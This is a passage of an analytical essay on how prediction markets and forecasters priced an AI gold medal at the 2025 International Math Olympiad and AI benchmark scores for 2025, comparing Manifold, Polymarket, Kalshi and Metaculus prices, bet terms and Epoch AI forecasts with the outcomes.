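| 329 | Ṁ290,000 | 43% | undated copy |

Each price is from no later than the day its copy was stored. The last copy shows more volume than the one stored on 9 July and doesn't mention an olympiad result, so its price is from early or mid-July. It may be from the days just after the contest, before anyone had announced a score.

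The best record of the price on Chen's market before the contest is a copy stored on 12 July, which shows 45%, after 2,900 people had traded about Ṁ5 million. That was slightly higher than the prices on Jack's market, as expected, because Chen's rules were looser.

The price on Jack's market fell 18 points between early April and late May, with no announcement to explain it. Unlike the ARC grand prize, the olympiad had a fixed date, so the passing of time was a reason to doubt a gold only if traders had expected to see a better system in the meantime. Some evidently had. On Chen's market, traders pointed out that there had been no news of AlphaProof since July 2024, and one replied that a second version would most likely appear around July 2025. The lack of news was weak evidence against a gold, because a company aiming for the olympiad had good reason to save its news for the contest.

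OpenAI also released o3 in April, but it was weaker at olympiad problems than some had hoped. Petrov and colleagues later gave it 9.1 points on the USAMO paper, about the same as Gemini. On the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a trader asked that spring what the case for NO could possibly be. The reply was that AlphaProof could not do combinatorics, had arguably been lucky with Problem 6 in 2024, and had taken days. Others expected OpenAI to spend far more on an attempt than the public could on o3-mini, but doubted that extra computing would help with every type of problem.

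By June, traders on Manifold had more reasons to sell. One spent Ṁ500 on NO because of remarks Terence Tao had made on a podcast. The trader took them to mean that AI could not finish the problems in 4.5 hours, and suspected that Tao had inside information. Others cited a study of competitive programming in which olympiad medallists found that language models often justified wrong solutions with confidence, or a short geometry question that o3 had repeatedly got wrong. Another trader guessed that the people proposing olympiad problems would test them on language models first and adjust any that the models could solve. Jack and one other trader thought this unlikely, since contestants have no access to AI during the contest.

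All of these arguments concerned public models or a hint from somebody who might know more. The traders had no information about the systems that companies were preparing for July. Manifold also had a market called *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal*, which was at 12% in a copy stored on 9 July, the same day as the 38% copy of Jack's market. Together, the two prices imply that about two-thirds of the chance of an AI gold came from unpublished systems, but only nine people had traded in the market on published models.

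### Real-money prices near 30%

A trader on Manifold quoted a price of about 30% for real-money markets. This matches an undated copy of the page for *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* on Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade event contracts for dollars. The page shows a YES price of 30 cents and $88,019 of trading. Its price chart ends around April 2025, when Jack's market was probably close to 69%.

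The titles of the real-money contracts did not mention open-source AI, but their settlement rules came close to requiring it. Kalshi relied on the IMO Grand Challenge committee and on XTX Markets, the trading firm that funds a prize for open mathematics models. The rules of Polymarket's contract, which appear in Accrue's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2025?*, named the Grand Challenge and the XTX prize as sources. The Grand Challenge required the AI to be public before the first day of the contest. A closed model from OpenAI or Google could win gold in the ordinary sense without either body ever confirming it.

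If both crowds thought a gold equally likely, prices of 30% on Kalshi and 69% on Manifold would imply that Kalshi traders saw a 43% chance that a gold, if won, would also satisfy these bodies. That figure is reasonable, so the gap does not show that people betting real money were more sceptical about AI. Using the Kalshi price as a forecast of what happened in July also requires correcting for the rules.

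Polymarket had much more trading than Kalshi. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* gives a total of about $1 million from 929 traders. That total covers the whole life of the contract, including months after the contest, and does not show the price before the contest.

### Metaculus on public models and on programming

Metaculus had a question much closer to the Manifold markets than its long-running one on open-source AI. An undated copy of *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* shows 15 forecasters and a median of 21 November 2025, with quartiles of 21 June 2025 and 25 August 2026. Spreading the probability evenly between the quartile dates gives about a 32% chance of a gold by the end of July 2025. This is lower than the prices on Manifold, as expected, because the question required a language model that the public could use. A quarter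 of the probability fell before the 2025 contest, so some forecasters were presumably expecting a test on an older paper or had not updated their forecasts.

A related Metaculus question, *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad in Informatics* (qumeric, 2022), had resolved by then. It concerned the programming counterpart of the IMO. An undated copy from Metaculus, with 40 forecasters, shows a median of 25 February 2026 and quartiles of 26 March 2025 and 4 October 2027. The final median, with 41 forecasters, was 28 November 2025. The question resolved as 3 February 2025, almost ten months before the final median and seven weeks before the lower quartile of the earlier copy.

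The crowd had expected a gold in programming to come later than it did. No informatics olympiad takes place in February, so the settlement must have been based on a model's performance on an earlier contest. Chen's market did not allow settlement on an earlier contest after Christiano's ruling, and Jack's rules had never allowed it.

The success did not carry over directly to mathematics. Programming is well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can quickly check whether a program works by running it against test cases. Proofs in ordinary language had no such check, as Petrov and colleagues' failed grading experiment showed. A trader in mathematics markets could reasonably have taken the result as evidence that forecasters were underrating reasoning models and still have expected proofs to take longer.

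### How Christiano would judge the bet

In spring 2025 a trader pointed out that the price in Chen's market had moved away from those of other markets on the 2025 contest, and asked Chen how he would settle his. The prices probably differed because Yudkowsky's looser version of the prediction allowed for a gold after July. Yudkowsky replied that he expected to work out with Christiano how their debate had ended, and hoped to explain the outcome in enough detail to help settle the market.

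Christiano later published detailed terms for his own side. He would concede if a credible public announcement said that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had fully solved enough problems on that year's paper for gold. He would ignore partial credit, as the Grand Challenge did, and would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. If the grading was uncertain, he would settle at his own probability that a jury would have awarded full marks. An AI that wrote in ordinary language could generate many proofs for a problem and choose among them, but only one final proof would count.

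Christiano's time limit was 4.5 hours for each day's three problems. If a company gave running times only for the problems its AI had solved, he would assume that it divided the remaining time equally among the others. For example, if the AI solved Problem 4 almost instantly, the day's other two problems would get 2.25 hours each. If the AI solved one of them in two hours, the solution would count. If it needed three hours, he would assume that the AI had run out of time on both. A company that gave no times for a system that seemed to need enormous computing power would get no credit.

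He also defined "built before" the contest. The software and computers had to exist by then, and somebody had to have chosen the settings. A company could not run a hundred full attempts and announce the best, but it could divide its computers among a hundred approaches and let an automatic rule choose. If a company reported its attempt within a week of the olympiad, he would give it the benefit of the doubt about later adjustments. These terms closed the gap that traders had found in Jack's rules, although they still depended largely on trusting the company.

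Christiano also said that in 2021 he had mainly worried about a traditional theorem prover winning gold in a year with a cutoff of 28 points or lower. He expected such a program to solve the two easiest problems, as well as geometry, three-variable inequalities, functional equations and equations in whole numbers. He thought a language model was very unlikely to solve hard combinatorics. The 2024 silver matched this description well. He estimated that these skills would be enough for gold in 10% to 20% of years.

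### Epoch AI's preview

Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* (2025) gave the most detailed forecast before the contest, a 70% chance that AlphaProof would win gold if Google released a result. Almost all of that probability came from the scenario in which the exam had at most one hard combinatorics problem. Eight of the previous ten olympiads had at least one such problem, but only three had two as hard as those of 2024.

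Epoch AI did not think such a gold would mean much. AlphaProof had solved Problem 6 in 2024 by applying the given property over and over, in effect a long case-by-case analysis. None of the seven solutions in the organisers' guide resembled AlphaProof's. Epoch AI gave only a 5% chance that AlphaProof would produce an impressively creative solution.

It gave language models a 60% chance of solving three problems, which would be worth a bronze or silver medal, and a 5% chance of solving Problem 3 or 6 or finding a creative solution to any problem. Google had recently reported that Gemini's unreleased Deep Think mode, which spends longer on each question, had solved Problem 2 of the 2025 USAMO, a medium-difficulty problem that other models had failed. But o4-mini failed all 100 times that Epoch AI ran it on the medium-difficulty combinatorics problem from the 2024 olympiad.

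The preview gave no probability of a language model winning gold, but these numbers imply that it was at most about 23%. Winning with five complete solutions would require solving Problem 3 or 6, which had at most a 5% chance. Four solutions would be enough in perhaps three years out of ten, and solving all four easier problems could not be more likely than solving three, which had a 60% chance. If the gold cutoff and the model's performance are independent, this route adds at most 18 percentage points. Epoch AI's actual estimate was presumably much lower, since it named a hard combinatorics problem as something no system was close to solving.

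Epoch AI's 70% for AlphaProof is easy to reconcile with the 45% on Chen's market. Epoch AI left out the possibility that Google would stay silent and dismissed the time limit as an engineering matter, whereas both Manifold markets required the AI to meet it. If traders shared Epoch AI's view of AlphaProof and ignored language models, a price of 45% implies a 64% chance that Google would both enter and finish in time. If language models offered an independent route with the full 23% chance of success, that figure falls to about 41%.

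## The olympiad results of July 2025 and how fast prices moved

Contestants sat the 2025 olympiad on Australia's Sunshine Coast on 15 and 16 July. Within five days of the second paper, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had announced gold-level scores. In Austin Chen's market on Manifold, the price of an AI gold was 45% in the copy stored on 12 July and had apparently fallen to about 26% by the time of the first announcement.

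### The first scores and a falling price

The first results came from MathArena, a project that tests language models on new competition problems before the solutions can reach their training data. According to Gary Marcus's *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, MathArena tried the public models Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, Grok 4 and a version of DeepSeek-R1. None would have won even a bronze medal. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with 13 of 42 points (about 31%), and Grok 4 got 5 points (11.9%).

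The test procedure gave the models a good deal of help. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) explains that for each attempt a model wrote 32 solutions, judged them against each other in a knockout tournament and submitted the winner. Each model made four attempts at every problem. Gemini solved Problem 3 at least once and came close on Problems 4 and 5, but no public model solved Problem 1, the easiest for people.

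*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, a round-up by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes people mocking the public models' results one day before OpenAI's announcement, so those results were out by 18 July. The best evidence of the price in those days is a comment posted on the forum LessWrong shortly after the announcement. The commenter remembered odds of about 50% a week earlier, which fits the 45% of 12 July, and about 26% just before the news. Another commenter there put the price before the announcement at about 40%, so 26% may have been a brief low, or the price on only one of the two main markets. If the 26% figure is right, the price fell about as far in a week as Jack's market had fallen between early April and late May.

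The fall from 45% to 26% cut the odds of a gold from 0.82 to 0.35. Traders were therefore treating the week's evidence, the public models' poor scores and the AI companies' silence, as 2.3 times as likely if no AI had won gold as if one had. The commenter attributed the fall to the silence. Much of the doubt in the price had been about whether any company would enter, and each day without news made that seem less likely. In 2024, a trader on Chen's market had already suggested that DeepMind might find an attempt too expensive.

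Neither kind of evidence deserved so much weight. The public models' scores had little bearing on unreleased systems, which already accounted for most of traders' hopes for a gold. The silence meant even less, though traders who did not know about the companies' arrangements took it as a bad sign. In a post that Mowshowitz reprints, the AI safety campaigner Mikhail Samin reported that the companies working with the olympiad's organisers had met them on 16 July and agreed to announce nothing before 28 July, so a company with a gold would have been just as quiet as one without. OpenAI was not part of the agreement, but it too held back its result until after the award ceremony.

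There is no evidence that anyone traded on early knowledge of the result. Several people must have known by 18 July, including OpenAI's team and the three former medallists who graded its proofs. According to a post that Mowshowitz reprints, Google also had its gold that afternoon. In July 2024 a leaked article had raised the price before the official news, but in 2025 the price fell, and nobody hinted at the result in the surviving comments. The trading history for that week is missing, so someone with inside information could still have made small purchases.

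Even Thang Luong, who led DeepMind's effort, had told executives beforehand to expect bronze or silver, according to TBPN Digest's *Human teenagers outscored Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the International Math Olympiad* (2025).

### Two announcements, two days apart

OpenAI was the first to announce a result, when Alexander Wei wrote on X at about 08:00 UTC (1 am Pacific time) on Saturday 19 July that an unreleased reasoning model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the main claims. The model read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language over two 4.5-hour sessions, without internet access or other tools. Three former olympiad medallists graded each proof independently and agreed unanimously on the final scores.

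The gold threshold that year was 35, and Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that 67 of the 630 human contestants won gold. OpenAI's score was also 35, so it would have dropped to silver if an official jury had taken one point off any of the five proofs.

Google DeepMind (2025) announced on Monday 21 July that an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think had solved the same five problems, also for 35 points. Olympiad coordinators marked its proofs by the criteria they used for the students. The company had obtained permission to publish a week earlier than the agreed date. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, points out that, unlike the system that won silver in 2024, the model read the problems without a manual translation into Lean and finished within the time limit. However, Google had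 trained it on theorem-proving data, given it a collection of good solutions to other problems and added general hints on olympiad technique to its instructions.

Both models failed Problem 6, as did most of the students. TBPN Digest reports that 569 contestants scored zero on it and six got full marks.

Saturday's announcement gave traders most of the news, and Monday's removed most of the remaining doubt. On Saturday the only grade was OpenAI's own, and some readers found the proofs, written in a clipped private style, almost impossible to follow. Terence Tao wrote that results depend heavily on test conditions. He said a team of students would do far better if they had several days per problem, worked together, or let their leader submit only the best of six solutions, and would look better if the leader could quietly withdraw them after a failure. He declined to comment on any self-reported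 result whose method the company had not disclosed in advance. A buyer on Saturday might reasonably have wanted a lower price because of these doubts. By Monday there was a second gold, with an official grade.

The size of that discount and the speed of the repricing are unknown. Every surviving copy of the two main Manifold markets predates the announcement, and the comments about it give earlier prices but no time for any later trade. The starting price was between 26% and 45%, so it could have risen by at most 55 to 74 points. Even a complete trading history would be hard to interpret, because the news broke at 4 am in New York and the time the price took to cover half the distance would partly depend on when American traders woke up.

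There is also no copy of Polymarket's contract showing the price before the exam, after the public models' scores came out, or on the day of OpenAI's claim.

### How the Manifold markets ended

Jack's market should have settled as YES, because Google's result met all of its conditions. Only the description of gold as "top ~50 human performance" could have caused an argument, since 67 people won gold and the two AI systems tied with the lowest-scoring of them. But that was a rough description of the medal, and the rules did not repeat it. No copy of the market from after the contest survives to confirm the settlement.

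The resolution of Austin Chen's market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, depended on Christiano and Yudkowsky. Chen had said that confirmation from either would be enough, even if the other disagreed, though he would first give them time to confer. Christiano's terms, published before the contest, fit the July results well. Each company announced its score within a week of the exam, reported running within the time limit and submitted one proof per problem. Christiano had also said he would not quibble over 6 points or 7, so even OpenAI's self-graded claim would probably have been enough. Tao's worry about silent withdrawals did not matter here, because Christiano was willing to count any company's success, however many others had tried and failed.

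Chen's market had probably settled as YES by the time a LessWrong commenter who had bet on a gold there reported a profit of 106 mana and 537th place among its "top traders". Manifold shows a list under that name on settled markets, and the copies of open ones lack it. The commenter remembered buying at about 20%, which fits either the months before AlphaProof's silver or the low point of the contest week. A page for the same question that reads "resolved Dec 9, N/A" is the cancelled cash version. One copy of that page dates from May 2025, so the N/A resolution is unrelated to the contest.

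Christiano and Yudkowsky had agreed that a gold would count as one bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favour. Mowshowitz thought the outcome less clear-cut, because Christiano had mainly doubted that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and none did. Christiano had put the chance of an AI solving it at 4%. By his rule, the hardest problem in 2025 was Problem 6, which both companies' models failed to solve. In 2024 it was Problem 3, because that was combinatorics and Problem 6 was algebra, so AlphaProof's solution of Problem 6 would not have counted even without the time limit. His 4% forecast therefore held up, but it doesn't count in his favour against Yudkowsky, who never gave a probability for the same event.

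Christiano had also written in 2022 that if an AI won gold, he might raise his probability of a hard takeoff, a very rapid jump to powerful AI, from 30% to 50%. He expected a smaller increase if it won without solving the hardest problems.

Markets that required a model from before the contest ended differently. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved NO on 29 July, after 35 traders had exchanged about Ṁ10,000. Its creator counted a model as public if outside safety testers had used it, but excluded internal Google systems such as AlphaProof. One trader had sold YES shares because a company might reach gold with a reasoning model and then need months to prepare it for release. This was close to what happened, as OpenAI said it would release nothing at that level for several months and Google planned to start with a group of trusted testers.

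The creator relied on MathArena's scores, but a trader objected that a new paper claimed a gold-level result for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already public. The researchers had built scaffolding around the model without retraining it, using prompts and automatic steps to produce, check and revise proofs. The creator replied that the researchers had given the model hints and drawn 20 samples for one solution. Someone who knows the answers can unintentionally steer a model towards them, and in the extreme case could paste the solution into the prompt. The creator offered to refund YES bettors twice their lost winnings if the same prompts took the same models to gold or close to it in 2026. This was a fair test because nobody could tune prompts to problems that did not yet exist.

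The same paper caused an argument on the market for models published before the contest. That market stood at 12% on 9 July. An undated Manifold copy from after the results shows it at 5% with 19 traders, which suggests they gave the paper little chance of counting. One trader, who declared a financial interest in the answer, noted that the paper mentioned small hints on Problems 1 and 2 but no time limits. The trader argued that scaffolding invented after the contest should disqualify the result in any case. The rules allowed claims until 1 September, and the final settlement is unknown.

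### Why Polymarket apparently paid No

Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2025?* was the largest real-money contract on the question, with about $1 million traded. Under its rules, which Accrue reproduces, the contract resolves Yes if "any AI gets a gold medal" by the end of 2025, as determined by the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize, which XTX Markets funds. The gold medal condition alone would have led readers to expect a payout in July.

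In the last trades listed on Struct, Yes shares sold for 0.1 cents and No shares for 99.9 cents, so traders expected a No payout based on those sources. The trades were five months old when the page was archived, and the page also lists markets on events of June 2026, so they date from around the start of that year. At least three times, one trader paid $99.90 for 100 No shares, to gain ten cents each time. No settlement notice survives, but the market very probably paid No. Newspapers had reported two golds in July, and anyone who still thought they would count could have paid a tenth of a cent for a share that would pay a dollar if they did.

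Neither gold met the criteria of the named sources. OpenAI and Google entered closed models that wrote in ordinary language, while the Grand Challenge required a public AI and formal proofs, and the AIMO Prize was for open models. OpenAI had turned down an invitation to a formal version of the contest about two months earlier because it was working on general reasoning without Lean. A third company, Harmonic, used formal proofs and solved the same five problems, but it held back its result until 28 July, and its model was not public before the exam either.

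A trader who bet in June that AI would win olympiad gold would have roughly doubled their stake on Manifold and lost all of it on Polymarket. Polymarket's No resolution does not show that AI failed to reach gold in 2025.

On 12 November 2025, Polymarket opened a contract for 2026 with the same two sources. It traded much higher than the first contract's apparent failure would suggest. In May 2026, Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* shows Yes trades between 60 and 72 cents, and Orrery's *The market moved* gives 73 cents. By early June, the price on Struct was 82 cents. Traders may have expected an open model to satisfy one of the two bodies that year, or they may have read only the contract's title.

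These prices come from a tiny market, in which 99 people had traded about $6,000 in total by early June. The price rose from 70 to 81 cents between a purchase of about $70 and one of about $7 the next day. After the July 2026 contest, a mirror of the page, *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* (2025), showed total trading of $10,014 and an end date still set at 31 December. It gives no price, so the contest's effect on the contract is unknown.

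### How surprising was the gold?

Epoch AI argued in August that the contest had revealed little about AI's mathematical ability because the choice of problems was unlucky. It used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, the American team's coach, who gives a 5 to problems that are very easy for an olympiad and a 50 to "brutal" ones.

| Problem | Field | Rating | Epoch AI's view of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
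| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | One insight is enough for a person |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | A long grind |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | The obvious approach works |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Straightforward, with many cases |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | The obvious approach works |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Needs creativity and abstraction |

An olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. The 2025 olympiad had five problems rated 25 or lower for difficulty and one rated 50, and only one other since 2000 had included five rated that low. AI systems had already solved harder problems than those five. AlphaProof solved one rated 40 in 2024, and Deep Think had solved one rated 30 by May 2025. Any system able to solve problems rated 25 but not 50 would have scored exactly 35, so the contest could not show where in that range the new models stood.

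Problem 1 asks how many of the *n* straight lines covering a triangular array of points can be "sunny", meaning not parallel to any side of the triangle. If *n* is 4 or more, one line must run along a side of the triangle. Removing that line leaves the same problem with one fewer line and the same number of sunny lines, so repeating the step leaves only the three-line case to check. A person can see this from a sketch and write it in a sentence, but the two companies' models needed paragraphs of algebra, which Epoch AI attributed to a lack of spatial intuition.

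Epoch AI did see an advance in reliability. With one submission per problem, the models wrote five proofs without a logical gap, in ordinary language that no computer program can check. This advance matters more for judging the forecasts than the article's title suggests, because errors in USAMO proofs were the main reason traders had doubted language models in spring, four months earlier.

On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Greg Burnham, who wrote Epoch AI's preview, acknowledged that he had not expected language models to improve at proofs so soon. His preview had given them a 5% chance of solving Problem 3 or 6 or finding a creative solution, and they solved Problem 3. In his defence, over 15% of contestants solved it too, a higher share than for any Problem 3 in the previous ten years. His 70% forecast for AlphaProof was never tested, because Google entered Gemini instead. Harmonic's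 success with a similar formal system suggests that the forecast was reasonable.

The easy paper should also have helped traders. Before the exam, they could not know that five of the six problems would be within reach. Judging by past papers, the chance of that was roughly one in 25. From 16 July, anyone could read the problems. An easier paper tends to raise the gold threshold, and this one left AI no room for error. But a trader who had noticed that only Problem 6 was harder than what Deep Think had already solved had a reason to buy while the price was falling.

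One LessWrong commenter complained that the gold should have been "priced in", arguing that if language models already score 30% on a test, they are capable of the task, and more of the same training will soon get them to 80%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had earned 5 of 7 points on one problem, so the commenter thought people should have expected a model to earn 5 on each of the six, or 30 in total, before long. The commenter suspected that people judge the distance between two scores by how impressive a human with each score would be, which makes high scores look further off than they are.

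The conclusion does not follow from the arithmetic, because 30 points would have earned a silver medal. Extrapolating from partial credit is also unreliable, since olympiad markers give little of it and gold in 2025 required five complete proofs. Another commenter, who was less surprised by the result than most, still called the rise from about 30% to more than 80% a huge jump. They estimated from Google's published USAMO results that Deep Think would have scored between 37% and 45% on the new problems.

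The commenter also suggested a trading rule, which was to look for supposedly hard benchmarks where the best score is already above 10% and bet on faster progress than the market expects. The commenter applied it to ARC-AGI-2 and bought shares, but sold them after discovering that the market covered only open-source entries to the prize contest, with about $50 of computing each.

A second sceptic wrote that the headline result "was obviously going to happen", so it should not change the mind of anyone paying attention. Garrett Baker replied that expecting an event some day is different from expecting it now, from this company, in this way. He had been fairly confident that Google DeepMind would achieve it first. The sceptic, who was the trader with the 106 mana profit, conceded that the market's fall from about 85% showed that many people had not expected a gold within months. The sceptic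 thought the date depended on how much effort companies put in and had no bearing on what language models could ultimately do.

Samin's forecast illustrates Baker's distinction with numbers. In 2023 Samin bet that an AI gold by 2027 was more than 70% likely, and after the results he called the olympiad markets "incredibly underpriced". If his 70% was spread equally over the contests of 2024, 2025 and 2026, each had a chance of about 23%. After 2024 passed without a gold, the chance for 2025 would have been about 30%, close to the market's price in the contest week. His 2023 forecast alone therefore doesn't show that the market was too low. His complaint may still be right, but it has to rest on what he learned after 2023, such as AlphaProof's near miss.

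The people building the systems were also surprised by how early the gold came. Noam Brown of OpenAI wrote that the result used recently developed techniques and surprised many of the company's researchers. A company benefits from making its success look sudden, so his remark deserves some caution. Luong's forecast of bronze or silver is better evidence, although it is second-hand, because he gave it to his own executives before the contest and knew far more about the system than any trader did.

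## How forecasts for the end of 2025 turned out

The July contest decided most of the olympiad questions, but forecasts about FrontierMath and ARC-AGI ran until 31 December 2025. By then the best FrontierMath score was 40.7%, and nobody had won the ARC grand prize. People who raised their FrontierMath forecasts after the o3 announcement mostly raised them too far, by about 10 points in AI Digest's survey and by 25 in a small crowd on Metaculus.

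### FrontierMath forecasts against the final score

AI Digest settled its survey question using Epoch AI's own tests, which gave a score of 40.7%. The table below compares the surviving forecasts with that score. A minus sign means the forecast was too low.

| Forecast | Forecasters | Median | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, undated copy from before o3 | 5 | 14% | −27 |
| Survey, answers before o3 | about 118 | about 11% | about −30 |
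| Survey, answers after o3 | about 235 | about 50% | about +10 |
| Survey, all answers | 353 | 40% | −0.7 |
| Manifold, 12 February 2025 | 14 | about 56% | about +15 |
| Metaculus, stored 22 February 2025 | 15 | 65.7% | +25 |
| Manifold, late October 2025 | 113 | below 35% | at least −6 |
| Metaculus, last estimate, undated | 22 | 42.4% | +1.7 |

The survey's overall median missed by less than a point only because the errors of its two groups cancelled out. Metaculus forecasters overcorrected much more. Their median was 27 points too low before o3 and 25 points too high two months later, in February, when even their lower quartile, 52%, was 11 points above the final score. The last Metaculus estimate was very accurate, but it took little foresight if it was made after 11 December, when OpenAI reported 40.3% for a new model.

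Survey respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result. Epoch AI found that 101 of the 132 valid ranges for FrontierMath (76.5%) contained it, close to the 80% expected with good calibration. However, all 132 people were forecasting the same event, so a single surprising model release could have made most of them wrong at once.

The survey's other benchmarks help show what people were reacting to. RE-Bench is scored so that 1 equals an expert's reference solution, and the others are scored as percentages.

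| Benchmark | Record before o3 | Record with o3 | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
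| FrontierMath | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

OpenAI had announced large gains for o3 on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath. Respondents' forecasts were 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, and the FrontierMath forecasts of those who answered after the o3 announcement were about 10 points too high. Respondents' forecasts were 20 points too low on Cybench and 13 too low on OSWorld, for which they had no o3 score to go on. Some respondents who gave high forecasts for SWE-bench Verified started from 72% and argued that scores usually climb quickly past the middle of the scale.

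This pattern suggests that respondents adjusted to the scores OpenAI had published more than to the advance behind them. A kind of model that had raised the mathematics record twelvefold was likely to do better at hacking and computer use too. Five benchmarks are too few to confirm this, however, and part of the Cybench error has a simpler cause. The survey gave respondents a starting score 10 points too low, because Binksmith and colleagues learned only later that government testers had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1.

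Some traders were much more optimistic than the survey's respondents. On Manifold's *Will an AI score over 80% on FrontierMath Benchmark in 2025*, people bet at 35% to 40% around the release of the Grok 3 model in February 2025. The market stood at 31% in a copy stored on 5 March and at 20% in one stored on 4 April. On Metaculus in February, forecasters put a quarter of the probability on scores above 78.5%. Two small crowds therefore put the chance of AI scoring roughly double what it did at a quarter to a third. The Manifold market settled as NO on 1 January 2026, after 115 people had traded in it.

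One buyer at those prices said a Polymarket contract on a score of 90% had made him confident, because 90% is much harder to reach than 80%. An opponent replied that he would call the Polymarket price "free money". According to Struct, that contract had 365 traders and $191,000 of trading, and its main source for settlement was Epoch AI. The final score was 40.7%, so the opponent was right.

A question in the Brown Forecasting Tournament on Metaculus covered a much shorter period. In mid-March, 14 forecasters gave an 18% chance that a language model would solve at least 40% of FrontierMath by 15 May 2025, according to Metaculus' *Will a large language model (LLM) solve ≥ 40% of FrontierMath questions* (2025). The question resolved No. If the chance had been the same in every two-month period, that forecast would imply about a 61% chance of reaching 40% by the end of the year, which looks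 reasonable beside the other forecasts from that spring.

### From above 65% to below 35%

In February 2025, traders in the cash version of Manifold's main FrontierMath market put 38% on a score of 65% or more and 12% on the range from 40% to 45%, which contained the result. By late October, traders in the play-money version put 57% on a score below 35% and 9% on the winning range. The forecasts had gone from too high to too low. The result carried 3.1 bits of surprise at the February prices and 3.5 bits at the October prices, compared with 2.6 bits for a forecast that gave all six ranges equal probability.

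The October price dates from between 17 and 29 October. A commenter on the page calls an Epoch AI article of 17 October "a few days" old, and the copy of the page was saved by 29 October.

The reversal happened mainly because progress on Epoch AI's tests had been slow. The best score for o3 in those tests was 18.7%, from the version released in April. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), the article the commenter linked, gave 29% as the best single run up to mid-October, a gain of about 10 points in six months. At that pace, the record would have been about 33% at the end of December, so the traders who bet on a score below 35% were making a sensible extrapolation.

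The same article made the highest range look very unlikely. Epoch AI had counted every problem that any model had solved in at least one run, and the total was 57%. To score 65%, a single model would have had to solve more problems in one run than all the models together had solved in more than a hundred runs.

The reversal looks larger than it was because the two markets differed. The 14 people trading in February were a different group from the 113 in October, and a few optimists can dominate a market that small. The October traders were also still arguing about whether AI Digest would accept scores reported by companies. If it did, OpenAI's 32% for o3-mini was already the record, and another three points would have taken it out of the lowest range. The 57% price on that range therefore reflected doubts about whether company scores would count, as well as doubts about progress.

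But the Epoch AI article also gave a reason to expect faster progress, Epoch AI's projection that FrontierMath scores would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. On a straight line from 29% in mid-October to 70% at the end of June, the score on 31 December would be about 41%, almost exactly the final result. The Manifold commenter who recommended the article to other traders instead cited Epoch AI's estimate that the models available at the time could reach at most 70% with unlimited attempts. Another trader objected that this was only an upper bound.

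One trader offered to stake Ṁ5,000 against the lowest range at 60%. When another asked whether this was based on inside knowledge, the trader claimed only "a vague intuition" about an OpenAI model at the end of the year with a lot of computing time. The intuition proved right when OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 with cutting-edge math capabilities* (2025) reported the company's claim of a record 40.3%. GPT-5.1, released four weeks earlier, had scored 31.0%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. The four-week gain was nearly as large as the gain in the six months to October.

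### What the 40.7% measures

GPT-5.2 almost certainly set the final score. Epoch AI measured 40.7%, or 118 of the private test's 290 problems, and OpenAI reported 40.3%, or 117. The AI news site Aigazine also lists scores above 40% for two settings of the model, high and extra high. If GPT-5.2 had solved three fewer problems than Epoch AI found, it would have scored 39.7%, and the range from 35% to 40% would have won on Manifold. The survey's median would have been just as good a forecast, so luck has a large effect on how accurate a price on a five-point range looks.

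The score also depended on which problems counted. Epoch AI had added the much harder Tier 4 during the year. Eric Neyman had asked on Manifold what would happen in that case, and Eli Lifland had answered that only the original benchmark would count. GPT-5.2 Thinking solved about 7 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems (14.6%), so including them would have lowered its score to 125 out of 338, or 37%.

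The number of attempts is a larger source of uncertainty. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the problems 32 times and graded 16 runs of ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's assistant that can search the web. It then counted the problems that each system solved at least once.

| Attempts pooled | GPT-5 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 27% |
| 2 | 35% | 34% |
| 4 | 39% | 40% |
| 8 | 43% | 45% |
| 16 | 45% | 49% |
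| 32 | 46% | |

Because lucky guesses are rare on FrontierMath, the pooled scores show which problems a system can solve at all, while the single-attempt scores show how often it solves them in one attempt. Each doubling of the attempts raised the pooled score less than the one before, and Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 would stay below 50% however many attempts it had. ChatGPT agent solved 14 problems that no other system did, probably because it could look up obscure results.

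AI Digest's rules excluded pooled scores, just as they had excluded o3's best-of-five result in software engineering. If the pooled score of 49% had counted, the survey's later respondents would have been almost exactly right, and the conclusion that they overcorrected would no longer hold.

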